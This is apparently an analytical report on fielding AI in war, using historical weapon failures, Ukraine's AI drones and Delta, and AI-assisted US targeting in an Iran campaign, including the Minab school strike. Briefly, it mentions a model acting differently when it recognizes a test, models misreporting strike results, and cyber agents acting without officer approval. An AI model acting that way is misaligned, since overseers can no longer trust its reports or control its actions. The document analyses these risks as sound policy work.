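| Mark 14 torpedo | Live magnetic shots after 1926; true running depth | The Navy trusted its test range | 25 months from Pearl Harbor | Wasted attacks that exposed submarines |
| Proximity fuze | Real targets, until after production had begun | Older fuzes were much worse | 16 months from first combat, for batteries and waves | Mostly wasted shells |
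| M16 rifle | The new powder's effect on rate of fire | The original powder was hard to mass-produce | 39 months from the powder change | Rifles that jammed in combat |
| Patriot, 1991 | Running for days at a time | Iraq was firing Scuds | 15 days from the Israeli data | 28 deaths |

The fuze succeeded despite taking far less time to develop than the magnetic exploder. It went from first experiments to combat in 29 months, while the bureau worked on the exploder for 19 years before the war. Both projects were highly secret, so secrecy does not explain the difference either. But the bureau hid the exploder's existence even from the fleet until 1941, whereas the fuze's designers went to the Pacific with their shells.

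Much of the explanation is what happened when each weapon failed. A dud proximity fuze left a ship about as well off as an ordinary shell that missed. A torpedo that exploded early could alert the enemy to the submarine, and a soldier whose rifle jammed might have no other weapon. In the earlier inequality, L was small for the fuze's common failure, and the designers made the probability of its dangerous failure tiny. Using an AI model to suggest which satellite images an analyst should open first could carry a similar risk. If the model ranks the images poorly, the analyst loses some time, provided there is still time to look at the rest. The harm from an error would not be limited in this way if the model decided which ships to sink.

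Gun crews could also see many of the fuze's failures, because they could usually tell whether their shells were bursting near an aircraft. Patriot crews had no comparable sign that their clock was drifting. Portable data recorders might have shown the drift, but American commanders refused to attach them for fear of shutting the system down. The Army learned of the problem because the Israelis did use recorders.

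Even when users noticed a fault, they had trouble convincing the people who could correct it. The torpedo captains complained to the office that had designed the weapon, and the office's statistics contradicted them. Firing torpedoes at a net or a cliff ended the argument because the result did not depend on anyone's reputation or on the suspect recorder. A military using AI to assess bomb damage could run a similar check by sending a drone to inspect a random sample of the targets the model had reported destroyed.

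Finally, the Allies at first limited the fuze to places where a failure would do the least harm and they could learn the most. Such limits can take little time. Restarting the Patriot every few hours would have taken about a minute and a half each time. In a blockade of Taiwan that lasted months, a commander could try a model in one headquarters or on one kind of target before extending its use. A landing might succeed or fail within days, leaving little time for such trials, so the limits would have to be ready beforehand.

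### How far the comparison holds for AI

Engineers can often correct software much faster than torpedoes. The Army changed Patriot's software six times during the 1991 Gulf War, but the fix for its clock error took five days to write and release and another ten to reach Dhahran, mainly because of wartime transport. A modern network could deliver an update in minutes, unless the PLA had cut or jammed it.

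A frontier model's errors may also be harder to correct. The clock error had a known cause and an exact fix. Once submarine captains knew the size of the depth error, they could compensate by setting each torpedo ten feet shallower. If a frontier model sometimes mistakes ferries for troop carriers, there may be no single line of code to change and no constant error to subtract. Engineers can retrain the model or give it new instructions, but either could change its behavior elsewhere, much as the M16's chrome lining reduced one malfunction and increased others. Even a correction made in hours would therefore need testing.

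AI failures could also spread faster than those of earlier weapons. Mark 14 torpedoes shared a fault that made them run too deep throughout the fleet, but M16 rifles corroded at different rates and did not all jam on the same day. Every copy of an AI model is identical, so a faulty update could cause the same mistake in every headquarters on the same day.

The Mark 14 torpedo is a better guide to failures that look like success. Its premature explosions, seen through periscopes, resemble false reports that radars have been destroyed, and its depth recorder resembles a model that grades another model after learning the same mistakes. The torpedo behaved differently on the range because the Navy had fitted it with a lighter practice head, which an inspector could weigh. It is much harder to check whether a frontier model is behaving differently because it recognizes the test.

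These four weapons can't be used to estimate how often early fielding works, because they aren't a representative sample. Three are famous because of inquiries into their serious failures, and the fuze is famous because it did so well. Hundreds of other weapons were fielded in a hurry, worked tolerably and were never investigated. A bad failure also doesn't prove that waiting would have been better. Without Patriot, the troops at Dhahran would have had even less protection from Scuds, and Rowland and Boyd insist that the Mark 14 was basically a good torpedo. The most useful comparison is between the torpedo and the fuze, because the same bureau managed both during the same war. It suggests that a military can use a new weapon in combat early and do well if it knows which failures it can tolerate and keeps looking for the others.

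## Ukraine's rapid adoption of AI in combat

Ukraine has fielded AI under some of the pressures that a war over Taiwan would bring. Its enemy is larger and richer, and jamming cuts the radio links its drones depend on. Danylo Tsvok, who leads the defense ministry's AI center, told AP (2026) that AI is "about our survival". Most of the software Ukraine uses in combat does one small job, such as keeping a drone pointed at a truck. Ukraine's record is good evidence of how fast an army can field AI, but weaker evidence about frontier models.

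### From workshop to front line

The typical weapon of the war in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small explosive-carrying aircraft that a pilot steers by live video. Jamming is worst as the drone nears its target. When the pilot loses the video, the drone usually crashes, according to DroneXL (2026).

Brave1, a government program for defense technology, lets pilots take a problem like this almost directly to the people who build the drones. It offers grants of up to 8 million hryvnias (about $190,000), according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *One billion for explosives, low-cost missiles, and agreements with Airbus and Saab*. It also runs an online market where units choose their own equipment. Units can pay with points they earn through confirmed strikes, as razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* explains. A company can therefore start with one brigade's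 small order and grow if the product works.

Many AI products don't reach the front. Brave1 lists over 300 AI projects, while more than 70 AI systems are in use at the front, according to The Kyiv Independent. Brave1's chief says in dev.ua's *We've made a huge leap. But there's still room to jump* that some startups took the program's money and never delivered, and that it has had to sue.

Much of the testing happens in combat. Tsvok said in LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026) that units themselves test what the AI center builds. Formal comparison came later. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes its first large test of guidance software under a single scenario in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometers, lock on to a moving armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away, and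 hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six companies passed, and the ministry recommended buying their products.

The test sets a low bar, since a drone that hits only half the time would pass half the time. It could help buyers choose among products, but it came after units had decided to use this kind of AI in combat and soldiers had begun using it widely. The ministry counted ten times as many successful AI-guided strikes as at the start of the year.

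The fighting also supplies training data. Drones record their flights, and people label the vehicles, guns and soldiers in the footage. The Insider's *General AI* reports that Avengers Labs, a defense ministry platform, holds about 5 million labeled frames. Companies can train models on these frames without seeing sensitive information. Another platform, Brave1 Dataroom, has helped more than 100 companies train over 80 models to detect and intercept aircraft and drones. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian firms prefer small models trained on small datasets. These models run on cheap chips, and engineers can retrain them quickly when the Russians change their camouflage or decoys.

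### One guidance module

The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company founded in 2023, built the TFL-1 to take over steering a drone when the pilot loses the video feed. The pilot finds a target on the screen and locks on. A computer on the drone then follows the target from one video frame to the next and steers toward it. The computer is a Raspberry Pi 5, a model popular with hobbyists, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

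One front-line unit ordered a first batch despite some skepticism, and its first ten launches all hit, according to RBC-Ukraine's account of a Le Monde report. The 58th Brigade has flown drones with the module since March 2025, its commander says in Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*. The Fourth Law announced mass production in July 2025. In September, Vyriy began building the module into one of the most common FPV drones, at 18,500 hryvnias (roughly $450) each, according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that about 20 brigades came to use the module. By July 2026, a newer drone could lock on to a vehicle a kilometer away moving at 80 kilometers an hour.

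It is harder to tell how many modules reached the front. The company says it can make hundreds of thousands a month (Anisimova, 2025), but that is a claim about capacity. CSIS gives a firmer number for AI-guided drones of all kinds, reporting that Ukraine began buying 10,000 in 2024. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones that year, so about one in 200 had AI guidance.

Most of the hit rates come from people with a stake in them. *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (Hubina, 2025) reports a claim by The Fourth Law's chief executive that the module makes strikes two to four times as effective for 10 percent more money. The 10 percent seems too low for a $100 module on a $450 drone. Ukraine's Arms Monitor puts the hit rate in combat at around 80 percent. CSIS, which interviewed officers and manufacturers, reports that autonomous navigation in general raised the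 share of attacks that succeed from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison, in which the same pilots attack similar targets with and without the software. The early trial in which all ten strikes hit is also weak evidence, because a drone that hits 80 percent of the time would get that result in about one of every nine such trials.

An American officer who spent six months with the US command supporting Ukraine is less impressed. He writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that experienced Ukrainian pilots often fly the final attack by hand because they hit more often that way. They can adjust their aim and notice when the software has locked on to the wrong target. The module probably helps most when the link to the drone is failing or the pilot is new. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use such drones in a day or less.

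But even a mediocre module can be worth buying. If a plain drone costs $400 and hits 15 percent of the time, each hit costs about $2,700. A $100 module pays for itself once it raises the hit rate above 19 percent. The US Navy accepted an unreliable proximity fuze for much the same reason.

### Delta

Drone operators also need to know where to send their drones. Ukraine's Delta software combines drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images on a shared map of the battlefield that troops can open on a phone. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) gives an eyewitness account of its use in a bunker on the eastern front. A red frame flashed around a running Russian soldier on a video feed. An officer entered the coordinates, a marker appeared on the map of every nearby unit, and three attack drones were in the air within minutes. When the first drone missed, the officer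 sent the location and the video to two other units.

Each marker shows the target's history, including who saw it, when, and which units have already attacked it. A battalion chief of staff told the reporters that the time from a sighting to the first artillery round has fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five.

Ukraine has moved quickly since the 2022 invasion in large part because it already had Delta and people who knew how to use it. Volunteers began building Delta after 2014, but the army largely resisted it until Russian columns approached Kyiv in 2022. The government extended it to all levels of the armed forces only in August 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI war room just got real* (2025).

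Troops logged 200,218 confirmed drone strikes in the system in June 2026, almost twice as many as in January, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (*The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*). These records let commanders see which units and drones do well. But crews earn points for confirmed hits, so they have much more reason to report successes than to report a strike on a friendly truck.

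Delta's AI, called Avengers, detects military equipment in the video. The ministry says it finds 70 percent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the footage it processes, in about 2.2 seconds each. The 70 percent figure doesn't account for false alarms, which matter more for anyone near the target. The software may also process only a small part of the video. Delta carries more than 75,000 streams a day, while Janes reports that the ministry's detection system processes over 100,000 a month. If the ministry counts both the same way, the software processes about one stream in twenty.

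### The small part played by language models

Narrow image-recognition models do all of this. General-purpose models have mostly done office work. Soldiers use them to translate, summarize documents and write software, according to the Modern War Institute article. Delta has an AI assistant that explains how to use the system. It handles about a quarter of the questions sent through the help window, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *AI assistant for DELTA is now available to all users*.

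Planning attacks with such models was still experimental in mid-2026. In July a military research institute presented Marichka, a system modeled on ChatGPT that compares the strength of the two sides and proposes options to a commander. Its developers hope it will do in minutes a job that takes a headquarters 6 to 12 hours. hromadske's *Ukrainian military unveils its own AI system, Marichka* (2026) reports that the prototype ran on training data, without classified information. In August Tsvok showed Méheut and Konovalova another assistant, SPECTR, which answers questions using data from Delta and other software. Commanders were soon to test it in planning attacks.

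Language models may already have a larger role through Palantir, the American company behind Maven. Its software helps Ukraine plan long-range strikes, and one of its products uses language models for military planning. But The Insider notes that Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defense minister, has not said directly which Palantir system the armed forces use.

After more than four years of fighting for survival, Ukraine had not visibly handed much of its combat planning to general-purpose models. This is some evidence, though not strong, against the idea that countries at war bring every new model into combat. Ukraine's developers were still working to connect these models to classified data, whereas the United States had already done so before its war with Iran.

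### Who chooses the target

The systems differ mainly in how much the operator has decided before the software takes over, and in what happens when the link fails.

| System | What the person does | What the software does | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avengers, in Delta | Checks each detection and puts it on the map | Flags likely targets in video | The map goes out of date |
| TFL-1 | Finds the target and orders the strike | Steers the last few hundred meters | The drone flies on to the chosen target |
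| Hornet | Confirms a target that the software proposes | Finds and ranks targets, then steers the dive | The drone picks a target and attacks |
| "Terminator" test, 2024 | Programs the drones before launch | Everything after launch | There is no link |

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that Ukraine's defense ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets, though the country has no official policy on autonomous weapons. KSE Institute (2026), a Ukrainian research group, found that humans still mostly remain in the loop when AI is used in the field.

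The Hornet is hard to reconcile with that rule. It is a $10,000 attack drone from Perennial Autonomy, the company of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Insider reports that a Hornet that loses contact selects a target and attacks it on its own. In that mode it is an autonomous weapon system. A defense source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. How many of those strikes were autonomous depends on how often the link failed before an operator had confirmed a target. The two modes differ in a single setting for what the drone does when it loses contact, so a military under heavy jamming could start making autonomous attacks without buying anything new.

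In the "Terminator" test, ten quadcopters flew toward Russian positions near Bakhmut with orders to attack anything they detected, according to a drone engineer who is the only source for the account. The engineer says that drones sent afterward to inspect found a couple of dead soldiers and a damaged truck. Ukraine accuses Russia of a similar attack in July 2026, when a small drone heading for a gas station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and its wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators, who are not a neutral source, examined the wreck and believe that AI chose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

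Ukrainian officials disagree about how much autonomy weapons should have. Fedorov has called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapon" and says only they can provide security. Tsvok told LB.ua that the real question is when full autonomy carries an acceptable risk. He gave the example of a gun turret facing the enemy's only approach, where there are certainly no friendly troops. Where civilians may be present, he wants a person to decide. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the drone maker Aero Center, told Air Force Times that his company's operators always command the final strike, though he also wants drones to need people less and less.

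Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion because operators are under pressure to defer to a faster machine. The pilots who switch off the guidance and fly by hand are a good counterexample, because they can see the target themselves and find out within seconds whether they were right. Hoskins's objection is much stronger for an officer who has 45 seconds to approve each target on a model's list.

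### Taiwan's drones

Taiwan's government has drawn on Ukraine's experience to argue for its own drones, but has struggled to fund them. The cabinet requested a special defense budget of NT$1.25 trillion, which the opposition-controlled parliament capped at NT$780 billion (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan expands drone defense plans as lawmakers boost funding support*). The cuts affected domestic drones, so in June 2026 the cabinet proposed a separate NT$210 billion for them (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *Cabinet proposes US$6.6 billion special budget for domestic drones*). The plan covered coastal surveillance and attack drones, along with small explosive boats. On August 27, parliament passed a larger version worth NT$240 billion ($7.6 billion) over six years (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan passes drone procurement bill allocating NT$240 billion for 6 years*). A week later, the cabinet requested another $4.6 billion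 for drones and missiles.

Taiwan's government wants some 210,000 drones, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan president pushes $8b military drone bill ahead of crucial vote* (2026). Ukraine built that many in about six weeks of 2024. The cabinet's original NT$210 billion works out to about US$31,000 per drone, nearly 70 times the price of an FPV drone with a TFL-1. Part of the gap is because a drone that has to find a ship far out at sea needs more range and better sensors than one that flies a short distance over land.

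Buying the drones will not be enough to give Taiwan the AI to use with them. Chao and Bresnick found that Taiwan's forces were still in the early stages of adopting AI. They also have no combat video for training it. Ukraine's labeled frames show tanks, guns and infantry, so they are little help in teaching a model to tell a troop carrier from a ferry. Taiwan can fill some of this gap in peacetime by recording the Chinese warships and civilian ferries that take part in exercises, but those recordings won't show how the ships would look through smoke and among decoys in a war.

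### What would carry over to the strait

Terminal guidance should carry over best to a Taiwan war. Matviyuk says automatic targeting catches fewer than half the targets in Ukraine because the rest are camouflaged, but that it works in massive offensives where targets are in the open. An invasion fleet would have nowhere to hide in the last few kilometers before the beach. The cheapest drones would do limited damage, however. The Fourth Law's own FPV drone can lift a warhead of at most 4 kilograms, which is small for attacking a large ship, so Taiwan would need bigger drones and would have fewer of them.

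Ukraine's way of improving its weapons would transfer to Taiwan much less well. The TFL-1 reached mass production about two years after its maker was founded, and a war over Taiwan might last weeks. Parts reach Ukraine's factories by land, whereas a blockade could stop shipments to Taiwan on the first day. CSIS reports that Ukraine has already had trouble with Chinese limits on the sale of drone components. Taiwan could expect China to sell it none. It might have to fight with only the drones and software on the island when the war began.

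Taiwan would also have far fewer chances to learn from mistakes. If a guidance program picked the wrong target once in every thousand attacks, it would do so six or seven times a day at Ukraine's rate of 6,600 confirmed daily strikes, and someone would probably notice. A force that fired 500 expensive missiles and drones in a short war would more likely than not never see the fault, and if it did, the first sign might be a strike on a ferry. Ukraine can use combat as the test because it makes so many attacks and most errors cost a few hundred dollars.

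For Taiwan, most of that learning would have to come before the war. A Modern War Institute article recommends that the US Army license Delta and train with it against stale data, decoys, hacked accounts and lost connections. Taiwan's forces could train the same way in peacetime, and they could also make small purchases and put crews in direct contact with makers. But they wouldn't face an enemy who is really trying to fool the software.

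Tsvok's rule for the gun turret is a reasonable guide to where Taiwan could use autonomy early. Water just off a beach under assault nearly meets it once civilian ships have left, but the middle of the strait does not meet it in the first days of a blockade, when merchant ships are still passing through.

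## AI in intelligence fusion and targeting

In Ukraine, AI usually helps with one step of an attack, but in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used Anthropic's Claude, inside Maven, for many more. They struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). That campaign is the closest precedent for how American headquarters would pick targets in a war over Taiwan. On its first morning, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The best-supported cause is an outdated database, but people still argue about whether AI helped the error get through.

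### The targeting chain

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that American doctrine divides targeting into six phases, from setting the commander's aims to assessing the damage. Suppose, for example, American officers suspect that a warehouse near a port in Fujian, the Chinese province facing Taiwan, holds antiship missiles.

The chain begins with collection, when satellites, drones and radio receivers gather raw data. A language model can read the overnight reports, notice that trucks keep arriving at a warehouse after dark, and propose a satellite pass for 2 a.m. But if it first guesses that the warehouse is military, it might keep steering the sensors toward evidence for that theory, even though a civilian business such as a seafood wholesaler also receives trucks at night.

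The next step is detection. Narrow image-recognition programs do most of this, and Maven began in 2017 as a project to sort drone video with them. A language model can also read the material that comes with an image, such as an intercepted call or an analyst's note, but it can drop a hedge when it summarizes that material. For example, an analyst might write that a long crate is possibly a missile canister, and the model's summary might list it as a missile canister.

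During fusion, Maven combines radar signals, images and communications into a single picture of the battlefield. A language model could connect a warehouse to a shipping record and an old database entry that an analyst might need a day to find. But if two reports repeat a third, the model may count all three as independent confirmations.

Officers then nominate the warehouse as a target and rank it against others. With Claude in Maven, commanders could ask for a list of enemy radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, ordered by strategic importance. A suspected target can rank high on such a list because it would be important if the suspicion were correct, even when the evidence is weak.

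Maven also suggests which unit should attack and with what weapon, and an earlier mistake can do more damage at this step. If the record wrongly describes the warehouse as an unstaffed depot, the estimate of civilian deaths will be close to zero and a large warhead will look acceptable.

A military lawyer has to confirm that the target is lawful. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and, when in doubt, to presume that a place like a school is civilian. A model can search for nearby clinics and draft the lawyer's memorandum in minutes. But if the memorandum relies on the same wrong record, it gives the lawyer no new reason to doubt that record.

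The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has described commanders approving a strike by clicking on a screen to choose a target and a strike package. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that once an operator approves a target, the software can connect the sensor to the weapon by itself. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet.

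A language model has little to do during the strike, because the missile's guidance system takes over. The model could still read new reports during the flight and warn that a bus has stopped outside the warehouse, but the warning helps only if the crew can divert the missile.

Finally, someone has to assess the strike's damage. Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. The model could falsely report that the strike succeeded. It could also wrongly report that the warehouse is intact, and a second missile may then hit it while firefighters are inside.

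### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

Palantir added Claude to its software in late 2024. Stanley said that Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems with one. Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Claude could have proposed new targets after reading raw intelligence or pulled existing entries from a list that analysts spent years preparing, and the count doesn't separate the two.

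*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that American forces attacked about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the campaign, and that xAI's Grok generated 2,000 of them. That is about 1,250 targets a day, compared with an average of about 340 over the full 38 days. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic after a dispute over military uses of its models, and other companies have taken over its role.

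Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools sift huge amounts of data in seconds and let leaders decide faster than the enemy can react. Officials also credit the pace with keeping Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. This is plausible, but it comes from the people who ran the campaign, who gave no figure for how many targets were wrong. The White House said every target was a legitimate military target, while news organizations found images of destroyed civilian buildings.

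### The school in Minab

The school building once belonged to a neighboring base of the Iranian Revolutionary Guard's navy. Between 2013 and 2016 someone fenced it off from the base, opened public entrances and painted the walls blue and pink. In February 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the Pentagon's records of foreign military sites, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that record to produce target coordinates without checking it against recent images.

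At least one Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school on the morning of February 28, while staff were calling parents to collect their children. Another hit a prayer room where children had taken shelter. Accounts differ on whether there were two missiles or three. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, reports that one surviving teacher recalled less than a minute between the first two. If that is right, nobody could have studied the result of the first hit before the second.

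Death tolls range from 156 to about 180. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) reported a toll of at least 175, citing Iran's ambassador to the United Nations. In April a local Iranian prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, including 120 students and a fetus. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) gives a range of 157 to 168. This estimate is the most reliable because Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

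A US government analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but nobody had linked the tool to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, also reports that staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

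Internal rules require the DIA to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. According to Woodcock and Dorsey, a former DIA analyst said in a Sky documentary that records had gone years without review and that leaders accepted this. Senior officers may also have bypassed repeated later warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to three sources in a CNN report relayed by The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

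The inquiry has stalled. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that the military had then opened a formal investigation. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was nearly finished, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had not ordered a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike. By then the military had had evidence for months that a strike had hit the school site, an official told the Associated Press (2026), but the administration had not directly accepted blame or released any findings. The investigation was still unresolved in late September, according to CNN's *Iranian president will talk about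 a deadly school strike* (2026). That month a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the strike may have been a war crime.

### Bad data or too little time

Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error behind the Minab strike, and called it human error in wartime. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a similar account from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The United States made this kind of mistake long before language models existed, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because it had relied on an outdated map. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* lists AI as the main cause of the Minab strike, but a program assigned that label, so it is poor evidence.

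Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI may not have created the bad record, but object that it helped turn the record into an attack so fast that there was little chance to check it. They think the slow parts of targeting are useful because they give people time to have doubts. Just Security suggests that Maven may have made a decade-old label look like the result of fresh analysis. The New York Times (2026) reported that information sometimes goes unverified in the opening days of a war.

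The evidence for bad data is much stronger. Time pressure is also a weaker explanation for a strike on the first day than for one in the second week. The school was a fixed building, its entry had been wrong for about ten years, and Central Command had reviewed its targets before the war. But a plan to hit 1,000 targets in a day also creates time pressure, because somebody has to check 1,000 files before the war starts. Investigators could learn more from Maven's logs if they show whether a model put the school on a list and how long each officer had the file open.

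AI could also have caught the error. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) notes that such platforms have functions that flag old data and prompt users to check newer images. Information about the school, including photographs, had been online for years. A model told to compare every target with public maps and websites might well have found the school. AI's largest role in Minab may have been as a check that nobody ran, or one that somebody ran and ignored.

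### How many errors would reviewers catch?

Experiments give some idea of how strong automation bias can be. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, while the others had only the instruments. When the computer failed to report a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the computer. When it recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though their instruments were correct.

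Knowing more about AI may help limit automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and leveled off among those who knew the most. Neither experiment tested targeting officers in a war, who have more training but also get less sleep and have more to lose by hesitating.

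*Integrated AI* quotes Palantir's Chad Wahlquist, from The Register, as saying that targeting work which would normally take 2,000 intelligence officers now takes 20. This is a supplier's claim about its own product. If 20 officers each spent ten hours a day reviewing targets, they would have a combined 12,000 minutes a day for the work.

| Nominations | Reviewers | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
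| 1,000 a day | 2,000 | 20 hours |
| 1,000 a day | 20 | 12 minutes |
| 1,250 a day (Iran, first 96 hours) | 20 | 9.6 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 20 | 30 seconds |

The last row uses a rate that Woodcock and Dorsey describe as a future ambition of the Pentagon. A reviewer with twelve minutes can open recent images of a building and look at a map, but does not have time to request a new satellite pass. If the target needs a second reviewer, each gets six minutes.

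Suppose 2 percent of the 1,000 daily nominations are wrong (an invented figure), or 20 bad targets a day. If reviewers catch 90 percent of them, two get through. If they catch only 35 percent, as the students did when the computer gave bad advice, 13 get through.

This calculation assumes that careful reviewers can find every kind of error in the files they have, but Minab suggests they can't. If half of the 20 errors come from an outdated database and the reviewers see only that database, they will miss all ten, however long they look. Even if they catch 90 percent of the rest, 11 bad targets pass instead of two. Adding reviewers would barely help, but a separate source would help them catch the database errors. If software compared all 1,000 targets with recent images and public maps and flagged 50 mismatches, spending half an hour on each would take only 25 of the reviewers' 200 hours.

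Witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The arithmetic supports their warning, but it also suggests that the sources reviewers use matter at least as much as the time they have.

### US targeting doctrine in 2026

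Under American doctrine, officers are already supposed to use current data and look beyond an inherited database entry. The doctrine also includes a separate, optional procedure called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether Central Command vetted the Iran targets.

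Requiring vetting of any target whose record is more than a few years old would address the failure at Minab more directly than a rule about AI. The obstacle is a shortage of targeting staff. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

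The former DIA analyst said that Iran has hundreds of thousands of potential targets and that analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of them. Checking 200,000 sites once every five years would take about 110 reviews a day. This is a good use of a frontier model in peacetime, because a false alarm would take up only some of an analyst's time, and a missed change would leave the record no worse than before, provided nobody took the lack of an alert as confirmation that the record was still correct. For a war over Taiwan, the same work would have to cover the Chinese coast, where warehouses and ports also change hands.

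### Moving ships in the Taiwan Strait

A building's database entry can stay accurate for years, but a ship's last known position is out of date within minutes. If a reviewer takes 12 minutes to approve a target that is a ferry sailing at 20 knots, the ferry may by then be four nautical miles away, anywhere in an area of about 50 square nautical miles. If the missile takes another hour to arrive, the area grows to about 1,800 square nautical miles, which in a busy strait could hold many other ships.

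A ferry's military status can also change. It might carry armored vehicles in the morning and civilians fleeing the fighting in the afternoon. The law requires a target to be military in the circumstances at the time of the attack, so a strike based on a classification that was correct yesterday could be unlawful today. The Minab error could recur with ferries like those Reuters tracked to a Guangdong beach in 2025. An analyst might reasonably mark them as PLA transports after such an exercise. In a war, a model that found those entries might put the ferries on a target list even if they had returned to carrying passengers.

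Frontier models could help keep these labels current. They would do best with ships that someone had watched since loading, and worst with ships that had switched off their identification signals or were broadcasting false ones. Each label would need a time and a source, and officers could set a time when their approval would expire.

Expiry times would greatly increase the reviewers' work, though. Suppose American forces are tracking 200 civilian ships that might be carrying troops, and each label expires after 30 minutes. Renewing them all would take 9,600 decisions a day, leaving the same 20 reviewers 75 seconds for each. The forces could lengthen the expiry time, track fewer ships or let the model renew labels when it sees no change. Letting the model renew them would save the most work, but an officer might then approve a strike on a ship that no person had looked at for hours.

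## AI agents in cyber operations

Cyber operations may be the first part of a war in which AI agents attack without an officer's approval. When a missile hits a target that a model suggested, an officer has at least formally approved the strike. In a cyber operation, a model with software tools can do all of the work itself, because everything happens on computers. Speed matters because defenders who notice an intruder may shut it out within minutes. Leaders may also see less need for approval when no weapon visibly fires, and the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons exempts cyber tools. Unlike a drone over the strait, a cyber agent can run in a data center at home, where jamming does not cut it off from the best models.

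### Where a person could approve

Attackers first pick a network and study it. They find a way in and move from machine to machine until they reach the one they want, where they may wait for months, copy information or do damage. Afterward someone has to check whether any intended damage actually occurred.

An officer could approve any of these steps, but approving all of them would be slow. Suppose an agent needs 200 actions to reach the computers that schedule a port's cranes, and each action takes a minute (the numbers are invented). Without review, it would finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes. If an officer spent five minutes reviewing each action, the operation would take 20 hours. If the officer approved only the entry into each new network and the final act of damage, with four decisions of 15 minutes each, it would take 4 hours and 20 minutes.

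That extra hour matters little when the attackers have had access for months, but it could lose them the whole operation if the defenders are already close to finding them. A harder problem is recognizing when the agent is about to enter a new network. If that is left to the agent and it fails to recognize the new network, it won't ask for permission.

### Capability and state use

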